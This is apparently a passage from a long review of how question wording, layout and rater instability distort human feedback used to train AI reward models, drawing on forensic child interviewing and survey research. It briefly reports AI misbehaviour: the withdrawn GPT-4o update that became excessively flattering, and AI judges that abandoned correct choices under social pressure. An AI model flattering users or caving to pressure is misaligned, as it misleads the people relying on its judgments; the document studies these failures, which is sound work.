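More importantly, the prompts varied while the question about harm stayed the same. The data show that some ratings are unstable, which probably makes them easier to lead, but they don't show that a leading question changed anyone's rating. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, and one example in the survey changed the question from how much people "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it. However, they report results for only two pairs of harm prompts.

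### Do unstable raters change the outcome?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random selections of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. In simulations, the researchers drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful.

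According to the main text, removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In the appendix, the label flipped for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the 18.6 per cent figure seems to combine the results of two different filters.

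The score may not measure reliability well. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater who separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme can look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 looks reliable. The flips show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

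One objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms had excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters handled unambiguous prompts sensibly. That makes general carelessness unlikely, but a person who passes the checks can still misread one technical prompt out of 150.

Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise. The reply is that errors from leading questions follow patterns in the wording and the task, so they may not cancel out, although noise models could perhaps learn to represent them. The difference between the reactor prompts and the software prompts suggests that the objection and the reply are both partly right.

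A critic might also point out that models trained on human feedback work well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the flaws in the feedback may be harmless in ordinary use, or that training may pick up robust patterns despite them. But the tests showing success may also rely on human judgments with the same flaws. They respond to the view that human preferences matter less now that developers train models on tasks with checkable answers by arguing that safety and personalization still involve contested judgments. They concede that full diagnostics cost money and that sorting ratings into valid and invalid ones requires assumptions. But they need only assume that some answers are non-attitudes, whereas standard practice assumes that none are.

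Raters' answers can change when they are asked again or in a different way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6 per cent of those where they had originally called one answer slightly better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to try four models. Even within one sitting, the model a person ranked first was also their highest rated in only 68.8 per cent of trials. Guessing among four models would give 25 per cent, so participants did have preferences, but the method of asking still affected which model came first.

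### Choice blindness

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later study of moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals of their answers.

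Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with 50 paid raters, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to present the rejected answer as the rater's selection and ask for reasons. Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One rater chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

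But raters who didn't object weren't necessarily fooled. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5 per cent), the reasons they gave fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Another 71 were too vague to match with either answer, as in "Good response. I like it". Only 42 (21 per cent) clearly drew on the swapped answer. Some raters may have written from memory without rereading the page. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since a paid rater has little to gain by reporting what looks like a fault in the website. Nine people never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

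The experiment also removed the main protection that raters have and witnesses lack, because the page no longer showed both answers. The swap came after the rater had chosen, by which point in ordinary work the developer would already have stored the correct label. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so the 91 per cent of swaps that passed without objection is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The result does give developers a reason not to treat a written explanation as proof that the rater held a firm preference.

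It also weakens a reassuring result from PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues showed participants a statement of their preferences about AI that they had written two years earlier and asked whether it still applied. Ninety-two per cent agreed. Asking people to confirm an old answer is close to asking a leading question, and Wu's raters often did not challenge a choice they had never made. Still, nearly half of the participants edited their statement when given the chance, so many did more than click "agree".

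### AI judges under pressure

Using AI judges may not fully avoid these problems. Wu had fifteen models each choose between answers in 200 pairs, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted this, but the other six accepted it in between 4.1 and 33 per cent of cases. The models could still read their earlier replies, and some needed them to catch the false statement. When Wu had the models first answer with only a letter, without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, while six models still caught nearly every false statement.

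Wu also tried open pressure, describing the model's choice correctly but saying that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4 per cent. Models that had reliably corrected a false statement about their choice abandoned the same choice when someone disagreed with it.

Having the earlier text available protected most models against a false account of what they had chosen, but it did not protect them against pressure to change their minds. Witness research makes a similar distinction between memory and compliance. The test is weak evidence of how often human raters would give in. It also covers only models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the strongest models have since surpassed.

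### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu then trained reward models on about 161,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. The smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy (how often it scored the winner above the loser) with 10 per cent swapped, and 4.5 points with 30 per cent swapped. But the average gap between winners' and losers' scores shrank much faster, halving with about 16 per cent swapped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one.

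The Bradley-Terry formula shows why wrong labels affect the two measures differently. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, which implies a score gap of about 1. If a random 10 per cent of labels are wrong, A will win about 68 of 100 comparisons and the fitted gap will fall to 0.77. If 30 per cent are wrong, A will win about 59 and the gap will fall to 0.37. A still scores higher in both cases, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher will barely detect the smaller gap.

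Wu also tested whether the damage affected the selection of answers by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. A model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet the damaged model gave its own picks increasingly high scores as it had more answers to choose from. Errors concentrated on close comparisons did far more harm than the same number of errors on clear ones, and people's preferences seem least stable on close comparisons.

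The 68 per cent agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough idea of how many labels might be wrong. If every rater has a true preference and independently reports the opposite in a share e of cases, two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.68 when e is 0.2. A fifth of the labels would then be wrong, more than the share that halved the score gap in Wu's smaller model. But the estimate is based on ten people, ignores ties, and depends on true preferences that may not exist. Wu's swaps also added to any errors already in the dataset. Because the swaps were random, they cannot show the effect of a leading question, which pushes labels in one direction.

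## Open and closed questions

A question is less likely to suggest an answer if it contains less information. People who interview children in abuse cases rank question types on this basis, and psychologists have tested this ranking for decades.

### The ladder of question types

*A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) describes five main types of question. The table lists them from the type that gives the person answering the least information to the type that gives the most, with an equivalent of each for someone judging a chatbot's reply.

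| Type | What the interviewer does | Asked of a child | Asked of a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Asks for an account in the person's own words | "Tell me everything that happened." | "What did you think of this reply?" |
| Cued invitation | Asks for more about something the person has mentioned | "You mentioned a car. Tell me more about that." | "You said the reply was cold. Tell me more about that." |
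| Directive | Asks for one kind of detail about something already mentioned | "What colour was that car?" | "Which sentence sounded cold?" |
| Option-posing | Raises something new and asks for a yes, a no or a choice | "Did he hit you?" | "Was the reply too long?" |
| Suggestive | Assumes something the person has not said, or shows which answer is expected | "He hit you, didn't he?" | "The reply was too long, wasn't it?" |

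Option-posing questions are closed questions, and suggestive questions are leading ones. Even an invitation can be suggestive. *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol* (Brown, Lamb and colleagues, 2013) gives the example "tell me everything about what happened at the ice arena", said to a child who has never mentioned an ice arena.

Interviewers should start with the most open questions and ask narrower ones only when they still lack something essential, because each closed question introduces a detail that may turn up in later answers. After a narrow question, they should return to an open one, for instance by following "Did you or your partner go first?" with "Tell me more about that."

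### Why free recall tends to be more accurate

Suppose a witness saw ten details and remembers six. If an interviewer asks what happened, she reports the six and is right about all of them. If the interviewer instead asks ten yes-or-no questions, she answers six from memory and guesses the other four, getting about two right. Her accuracy drops from 100 to about 80 per cent. The interviewer gets about eight correct answers instead of six, but can't tell which of the ten were guesses.

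In this example the open question gets a more accurate answer because the witness chooses what to report and leaves out what she doesn't know. She could do the same with the closed questions if she felt free to answer "I don't know". Part of the advantage of open questions is therefore that they let people decline to answer, which closed questions can also do.

Witnesses also decide how sure they need to be before they mention something. In a meta-analysis of a written interview that witnesses complete alone, Horry (2020) notes that it usually produces more correct and more incorrect details. This pattern suggests that people lower their threshold for reporting. Pressing people for every detail with an open question may make their answers less accurate in the same way.

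Lamb and colleagues suggest another reason. People have to search their own memory to answer an open question, while a closed one often requires them to recognise an option the interviewer has supplied. Someone with no memory of the matter can still pick an option.

### How large the difference is

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what happened. Brown, Lewis and Lamb (2015), in *Preserving the Past*, staged and filmed a safety lesson in schools that included three activities and an argument between two of the adults. They interviewed the children six months later, having already interviewed some of them a week after the lesson. The table shows results for children without intellectual disabilities who were first interviewed at six months.

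| Question type | Accuracy, ages 7–12 | Accuracy, ages 4–9 | Share of all information, ages 7–12 | Share of all information, ages 4–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 88% | 92% | 30% | 17% |
| Cued invitation | 78% | 81% | 33% | 27% |
| Directive | 69% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| Option-posing | 55% | 63% | 8% | 12% |

Accuracy fell with each step away from open questions. The older children's answers to option-posing questions were only slightly more accurate than random guesses would be on yes-or-no questions.

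However, the table probably exaggerates the harm that closed questions do. Interviewers kept the narrower questions for points that the children had omitted or left unclear, which tend to be the ones they remember worst. In the invented example, an interviewer who asked yes-or-no questions only about the four forgotten details would get answers that were 50 per cent accurate, but only because the witness was guessing about details she would otherwise have left out.

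The gap was much smaller in an experiment by Brown, Lamb and colleagues. In it, 128 children aged five to seven dressed up as pirates for a photograph and described it four to six weeks later. Answers to invitations were 87 to 89 per cent accurate, depending on the order of the interview, compared with 78 to 81 per cent for suggestive questions. One likely reason is that many of the suggestions were true. The researchers counted "What color was the sword?" as suggestive if the child had not mentioned a sword, but a pirate costume may well include one. Interviewers never used option-posing questions about the photograph, so we can't tell from this experiment how those compare.

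The children's practice beforehand also affected their accuracy. Some warmed up by answering directive and yes-or-no questions about themselves and a recent event. This group was 70 per cent accurate about the photograph when interviewers first asked about a fire station visit that had never happened, and 88 per cent accurate when the photograph came first. The order had no significant effect on children who had warmed up with open questions. Closed questions may therefore teach people that their job is to supply an answer, which could also apply to a rater who has just clicked through 200 forms.

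In real investigations, researchers have no film to check answers against, so they rely on indirect signs of accuracy. Children contradict themselves more often after option-posing and suggestive questions than after invitations. In one study, suspects were more likely to confirm details that children had given in reply to invitations, although few details came up in both accounts. Lamb and colleagues report that a single open prompt brings out three to five times as much information as a more focused one.

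### What the NICHD protocol changed

By the 1990s most experts recommended open questions, but most interviewers did not ask them. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) responded with a script for interviewing children, now called the NICHD protocol. The interviewer first tells the child that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and that the child should correct the interviewer's mistakes. The child then practises by describing a recent neutral event in detail. Next, the interviewer raises the matter under investigation as openly as possible, and gradually moves to more closed questions. According to In-Mind's *Asking Children to Talk About Abuse*, police in fourteen countries have adopted the protocol.

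Lamb and colleagues, who include the protocol's developers, reviewed field studies in four countries. Interviewers who followed the script used at least three times as many open prompts as before and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. Preschool children gave about half of their relevant details, and more than 80 per cent of their first disclosures of abuse, in reply to free-recall prompts. Even so, option-posing and suggestive questions still produced about a quarter of the details.

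The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US government, describes a study of 11 detectives in Salt Lake County before and after they learned the protocol. Prosecutors filed charges more often in the later cases, which suggests they found the children's accounts more usable, but a charge doesn't establish that an account was accurate.

### What open questions cost

Answers to open questions leave things out. In the safety lesson experiment, Brown, Lewis and Lamb used a checklist of 311 elements, and the older children without disabilities gave about 90 details on average, even with narrower questions to help them. Young children volunteer the least. In Lee and Shin's (2025) *Effects of the narrative elaboration technique and open-ended rapport*, 60 children took part in a photography game and then described it. The average free-recall score was 0.17 at ages five and six,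 and 0.43 at seven and eight. The younger children in the safety lesson study gave more of their information in reply to directive questions than to any other type, though that information was less accurate.

Some people also have reasons to say nothing. Lamb and colleagues note that more than a third of suspected child abuse victims do not report abuse in a formal interview. An open question makes it easy for these children to avoid the subject.

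Another drawback of open questions is the effort it takes to keep interviewers asking them. Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision*, trained 21 experienced interviewers in one of four ways and compared 96 of their later interviews with 96 earlier ones. Interviewers who only learned the principles, or who also practised a script for the opening part, did little better than before. Those who used the full protocol and kept attending monthly workshops clearly improved. In a related study, interviewers began to return to closed questions within six months after their supervision and feedback ended.

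Two recent studies from Norway show how far interviewers can depart from their training. *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* (Johnson, Grung and colleagues, 2025) analysed 256 police interviews with children aged two to six. The officers' training model emphasised open questions, but only 2.7 per cent of their 39,483 prompts about the alleged abuse were invitations. In 224 of the interviews, no officer asked the child for a general account of what had happened. When officers did ask, the children gave relevant information about 70 per cent of the time, so a lack of useful answers doesn't explain why officers asked so rarely.

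In *And Then He Hit Me*, Røed, Baugerud and colleagues (2025) looked at 131 interviews in which preschool children disclosed abuse. The officers had completed two courses of an estimated 420 hours each. The last question before the disclosure was directive in 49 per cent of cases, suggestive in 28 per cent and option-posing in 14 per cent. Only one disclosure followed a general invitation, which was the 110th prompt in that interview. Children can't respond to invitations they aren't given, so the contrast with the 80 per cent in the earlier review doesn't show that Norwegian children need direct questions.

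Interviewers drift into closed questions because they need particular facts, such as a name or a date, and a closed question seems the fastest way to get them. Practitioners consulted for *Improving Interviews with Children in Abuse Cases* (Morlat and Alison, 2026) also mentioned limited time. A developer who needs 100,000 labels by the end of the month is under similar pressure.

### When a form does the interviewing

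A form asks everyone the same questions, so the wording can't change from one respondent to the next, but any fault in its design affects everyone. Apps that let victims record harassment or violence are a useful comparison for AI feedback, since in both cases people answer questions on a screen.

Stevens, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *A critical analysis of gender-based violence reporting and evidence building applications*, tested 13 such apps by filing mock reports. They found no leading questions, and 12 apps had at least one open question. But only three began with an invitation such as "What happened?", and eight used closed formats such as drop-down menus. Only two gave ground rules, such as telling users they could say they did not know.

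A menu can constrain an account without containing a leading question. A victim whose experience isn't listed has to choose the nearest item or leave the question blank, and may conclude that what happened doesn't count. If she then writes an account in her own words, she has already read the developer's categories. Stevens and colleagues judged the apps' design but didn't measure the accuracy of real reports, so it is unknown how much harm these menus do.

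### Four ways to ask about AI output

Human feedback for AI training ranges from a single click to a conversation. These formats differ in how much a person can say and how much work it takes to use the answer.

A thumbs-up button is a closed question that barely specifies what to judge, so it is quick to answer but hard to interpret. A user may click because the reply was correct, because it was kind or because it agreed with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained partly with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the new reward had probably weakened the one that limited flattery. The update contained other changes, so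 the clicks may not have been the only cause.

A fixed scale records how strongly someone feels, which a click can't, but not why. The same score may also mean different things in different ratings, as the PRISM scores for greetings suggest. Separate scales for accuracy, tone and length capture more of the rater's reasons, but only those the developer thought of.

A single written sentence can carry a lot of information. A rater who writes "the summary leaves out the verdict" has told the developer what to fix. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues used such comments to train a model in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). People commented on the model's summaries, and the model used each comment to produce several revised versions. The researchers kept the version that best matched the comment and trained the model on it. With only 100 comments, a version of GPT-3, now long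 outdated, reached roughly the level of human summarisers.

Many written comments, such as the vague explanations some of Wu's raters gave, contain far less information. A text box lets raters answer fully, but a rater who is paid the same for writing "Good response" has little reason to write more.

When someone's only feedback is "Good response", an interviewer can ask what was good about it, and a language model can now do this with many people. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which a model questioned people about their preferences in recommending content, checking email addresses and making moral judgments, then predicted their decisions in new cases. The conversations were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples that people produced without help, and people found that they took less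 effort. But some versions asked yes-or-no questions or presented borderline cases, so the test did not cleanly compare open questions with closed ones.

In 2025, Anthropic used its tool Anthropic Interviewer to interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work. Researchers approved a plan, and the company's model Claude conducted each interview. Participants described 65 per cent of their use as working together with AI rather than handing tasks over to it. In Anthropic's earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, that share was 47 per cent. The two groups of users differed, which may explain the gap. Participants may also have described their habits as they would like them to be, which can happen even when the questions are open.

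A model also has to keep asking good questions, as a human interviewer does. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, showed a film to 78 children aged six to eight. For about half of the children, ChatGPT wrote the questions and a researcher asked them. People without interview training questioned the rest. ChatGPT's proportion of recommended questions was no higher than the untrained interviewers'. It asked fewer questions and got about as much correct information. It also got less false information in total, but the same amount per question. Current models are far more capable and may do better with suitable instructions. A chatbot can also mislead the people it interviews if its questions contain false details.

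### How suggestion returns when someone codes the answers

A reward model is usually trained on labels that record which answer the rater preferred. If the rater writes comments instead, someone has to code them, or convert them into labels or scores. The coder does this by answering a closed question about each comment, and that question can be just as leading as one put to the rater.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove limescale from a kettle. The chatbot tells them to boil equal parts vinegar and water, leave the mixture for an hour and rinse. A rater thinks the steps are clear but wonders how to get rid of the vinegar taste.

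If the form asks "Was this reply helpful? Yes or no", the rater clicks "yes", and the developer never learns about the vinegar. If it asks "Did the reply leave out anything important? Yes or no", the same rater, with the same opinion, may also click "yes", which now counts against the reply.

If the form asks "What did you think of this reply?", the rater might write, "Clear steps. I'd want to know how to stop the tea tasting of vinegar." This records a strength and a weakness that the developer didn't have to think of in advance. But the comment doesn't cover whether the reply's equal-parts mixture is right. The rater may have known that it was, or may never have considered it. A developer who needs to know about accuracy still has to ask about it and let the rater answer "I don't know".

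A coder who then has to label the comment "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" will probably choose "satisfied", while one who has to mark whether it reports a fault will choose "yes". The coder is now answering the same two yes-or-no questions instead of the rater. If the coding instructions add that users often complain about missing steps, a coder, human or machine, may start to find that complaint in comments that barely hint at it.

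Coding can be reliable when the categories are clear. In the safety lesson study, coders compared children's statements with the checklist, and their agreement averaged 0.91, where 1 is perfect. However, they could use a script and a film to determine what was correct, and coders deciding whether "it was fine, I suppose" is praise have no such record. High agreement also doesn't rule out suggestion, because two coders with the same slanted instructions could agree perfectly.

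One lasting advantage of open feedback is that, if the developer keeps the original comments, someone else can code them again with different instructions and see how many labels change. A developer who stored only which option the rater clicked would have to go back to the rater.

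## The wording and order of rating questions

Changing one word in a closed question, or moving the question elsewhere on the form, can change the answers even when the options stay the same. Survey researchers have studied such effects since the 1940s, and people who collect labels for AI have since found them in their own data.

### Forbidding, allowing and agreeing

In 1941 Donald Rugg asked one group whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should forbid them. Someone who wants the speeches to be legal should say yes to the first question and no to the second. But the share who said no to "forbid" was 21 percentage points larger than the share who said yes to "allow", as Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) report in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*.

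Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook extract. If so, the word changed what people were thinking about. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* instead suggests that people hold the same attitude under both wordings but translate it into "yes" and "no" differently. The leading hypothesis is that people with moderate views find "yes" too extreme an answer to either question.

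Suppose that 40 of 100 people firmly want the speeches allowed, 39 firmly want them forbidden, and 21 are moderates who say no to both questions. Then 40 people say yes to "allow" and 61 say no to "forbid", which reproduces Rugg's gap without anyone changing their mind. Neither wording is correct. A developer could find the same gap between "Should we allow the assistant to give this answer?" and "Should we forbid the assistant to give this answer?" If moderate raters say no to both, the public will look stricter on the first question than on the second.

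Other researchers repeated the experiment on other topics. The size of the gap varied by question, and its direction sometimes reversed. A meta-analysis by Holleman still found that, on average, people say no to "forbid" more often than they say yes to "allow".

With most other pairs of words, researchers more often report the opposite pattern, called acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. In a 1967 study, people were more likely to agree with most positive statements, such as that advertising leads to better products, than to disagree with the negative versions. A 1974 study found the same for seven of twelve statements. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions one explanation, which is that people don't like to contradict a questioner who seems to have authority.

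The experiments by Kamoen and colleagues are the closest of these to AI feedback, because the participants judged pieces of writing. The researchers ran twelve split-ballot experiments, which randomly give respondents different wordings of the same question. Dutch speakers read a text, such as a magazine for people with epilepsy or an appeal for organ donors. One group then rated how far they agreed that the text was, for instance, personal, another rated how far they agreed that it was impersonal, and a third placed it on a scale from personal to impersonal.

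For five of the thirteen pairs of adjectives, readers judged the texts more favourably when the wording was negative, and for the other eight there was no general difference. For example, readers rated texts as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when the statement said "impersonal" than when it said "personal". Acquiescence would have had the opposite effect, with the texts doing best under the positive wording. The results varied so much between experiments that a new one could easily find no effect.

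A developer therefore can't correct for wording by subtracting a standard amount. "This reply is unhelpful. Do you agree?" might produce harsher or kinder ratings than "This reply is helpful. Do you agree?", and the only way to find out is to try both.

### Which label comes first

Researchers who build datasets for detecting abuse often ask raters whether each message contains hate speech and whether it contains offensive language. Beck and colleagues (2022) varied the order of these two questions. Raters found hate speech in 46.6 per cent of tweets when the hate speech question came first and in 39.3 per cent when it came second.

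In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked whether such differences also affect models trained on the labels. They recruited 917 raters in the United States to label 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts. Three raters labelled each tweet in each layout. All raters read the same definitions and examples beforehand.

| Layout | Tweets labelled hate speech | Tweets labelled offensive |
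|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Up to 50 tweets for offensive language, then the same tweets for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

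Raters were least likely to label a tweet as both hate speech and offensive when both options were on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that some raters ticked one box and moved on even though both applied. Seeing the labels together may also have led raters to contrast them, so that a tweet they would have called offensive on a separate screen seemed merely rude next to the hate speech option. The hate speech button always came first in the list, so its position may have mattered too. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

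Order had a smaller effect than in Beck and colleagues' study. Raters found 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points more hate speech when they looked for it first. For offensive language, order made almost no difference when the questions alternated, but raters who had already gone through the whole batch once found 4.6 points less of it. Kern and colleagues think the raters may have been tired or bored by then, though they did not test this.

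Earlier items can affect how raters score later ones, even when the question stays the same. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order, which keeps this effect from always falling on the same text but also makes raters disagree for reasons unrelated to their views.

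It is hard to say which of the five layouts is leading, because nobody knows what share of the tweets "really" contain hate speech. The layouts produce different answers, though none adds evidence about any tweet. A developer who had used only one would have seen a single percentage, with no sign that it depended on the layout.

### What the trained models picked up

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each layout, using BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They trained on 2,250 of the tweets and tested on the other 750, which also had labels from each of the five layouts.

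On test labels from all the layouts combined, the balanced accuracy of the offensive-language models (the average of their accuracy on offensive tweets and on the rest) ranged from 77.2 per cent for the one-screen layout to 80.2 per cent for one of the two-screen layouts. For hate speech, the range was 68.1 to 70.4 per cent. Models from different layouts also classified some tweets differently, with chance-corrected agreement between pairs of offensive-language models ranging from 0.68 to 0.90.

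The layouts seem to have produced labels that differed in how clean or how strict they were. Offensive-language models trained on one-screen labels did worse than the others on every test set, and models trained on labels from any layout scored lower on some test sets than on others. Models did not do best on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if they had learned a distinct idea of hate speech from each layout.

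This is mildly reassuring, since it gives no sign that the models had learned the quirks of a particular screen. But it also means the test's layout can raise or lower a model's score. A developer who sees a poor result may blame the model when the problem is in the test labels.

These comparisons could fail to show that a layout only changed how strict raters were. If one layout makes raters slightly more likely to label any tweet as hate speech, a model trained on their labels will flag more tweets but may still rank them in the same order, from mildest to worst. Kern and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on ranking, and found smaller differences between training layouts.

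### When language models answer the questions

In 2023, Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether language models were also sensitive to layout. Several of them tested this in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) by having seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under twelve designs. The designs varied in whether the model gave the two labels together or separately, the order of the labels, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same.

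A model that labelled the tweets three times under one design was very consistent, with a median agreement of 0.91. When the design changed, its agreement with its own earlier labels fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent. Much of that range came from differences between models, which averaged from 18.6 to 39.8 per cent. But even apart from those differences, the design changed the models' labels more than the five layouts had changed people's. Reiter and colleagues put the spread at 1.4 times the human figure for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech, though the people and the models did not see the same set of designs.

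The effects didn't always go in the same direction either. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the share that models called offensive by about 2.7 points. When shown six tweets at once, three of the models labeled more tweets as hate speech and four labeled fewer. Even asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points.

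Wording also seems to affect models unpredictably. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models on several kinds of question, including agreement questions and questions using "forbid" or "allow", and found that the models generally did not reproduce the human patterns. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* used 37,975 question variations and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of acquiescence. In the tests for *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

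Testing a form on a language model is therefore a poor way to predict how people will respond to it, and a form that works well with people may not suit an AI rater. Reiter and colleagues did not train anything on the models' labels, so they could not say how far the differences would carry over to a trained system. Their seven models, which included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, are also no longer the strongest available.

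### Rewording the question on purpose

All of these researchers treated wording and layout as sources of error, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to try to bring people's choices closer to what a learning algorithm assumes. Such an algorithm has to assume something about how people arrive at their preferences, and if the assumption is wrong, it will learn the wrong thing from their choices. Researchers usually respond by improving the assumption.

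The raters watched a vehicle move around a grid. Each move on an ordinary road lost one point, a coin earned one point, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50. The raters learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. The algorithm received only their preferences and had to infer the point values from them.

Suppose path A picks up one coin but wanders, scoring −2 and ending one square closer to the destination. Path B heads straight for the destination, scoring −3 and ending three squares closer. A rater who goes by the points collected on the path, which researchers call its partial return, should prefer A. A rater who goes by the quality of the driving should prefer B, because the two extra squares of progress are worth more than the coin. Researchers measure the quality of the driving by regret, which is how far a path falls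 short of the best possible driving. A has a regret of 1 and B has a regret of 0.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73 per cent of the time if the algorithm uses partial returns, and B about 73 per cent of the time if it uses regret. If the algorithm assumes partial return but the raters judge the driving, it will infer incorrectly what earns points.

The researchers tried three ways of getting raters to judge paths by either partial return or regret. They displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, trained raters to calculate either one, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage raters to use partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to use regret.

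| Intervention | Raters per group | Did choices move towards partial return? | Did choices move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then rating a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

Displaying the figures worked, but it is only a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew the correct points would not need to ask anyone. Training worked within one game, but when raters moved to a second game with different rules, those who had learned to calculate regret followed it no more closely than untrained raters did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue.

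Changing the question had the weakest effect on raters' choices, but it takes almost no effort. The points that the algorithm inferred also led to near-optimal driving more often with either new question than with the neutral one, provided that the algorithm assumed the standard matching the new question.

In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, to separate good decisions from good luck. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that raters would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had collected. Raters' choices moved in that direction, but not significantly. They did move significantly towards regret, which the question was not meant to encourage.

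Each group in these experiments had only nine people, who supplied at most 450 comparisons, so one or two unusual raters could have affected the result. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main question experiment because they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. The remaining raters knew exactly how many points everything was worth, whereas someone comparing two replies about a bereavement has no point values to consult. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that most feedback on language models concerns single replies, for which the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. They expect their methods to matter more when people judge long series of actions.

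### Clearer measurement or a leading question?

The new questions are arguably clearer because "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. Two raters who want the same thing can give opposite answers if one counts points and the other judges the driver's decisions. Asking about decision-making makes clear which to do, without favouring path A or path B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how raters express their underlying values, not the values themselves.

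However, the researchers chose the wording to make the answers fit the algorithm, so the better fit isn't evidence that people naturally judge paths this way. And although the question doesn't favour A or B, over thousands of comparisons it gives a slight advantage to every path that heads straight for the destination.

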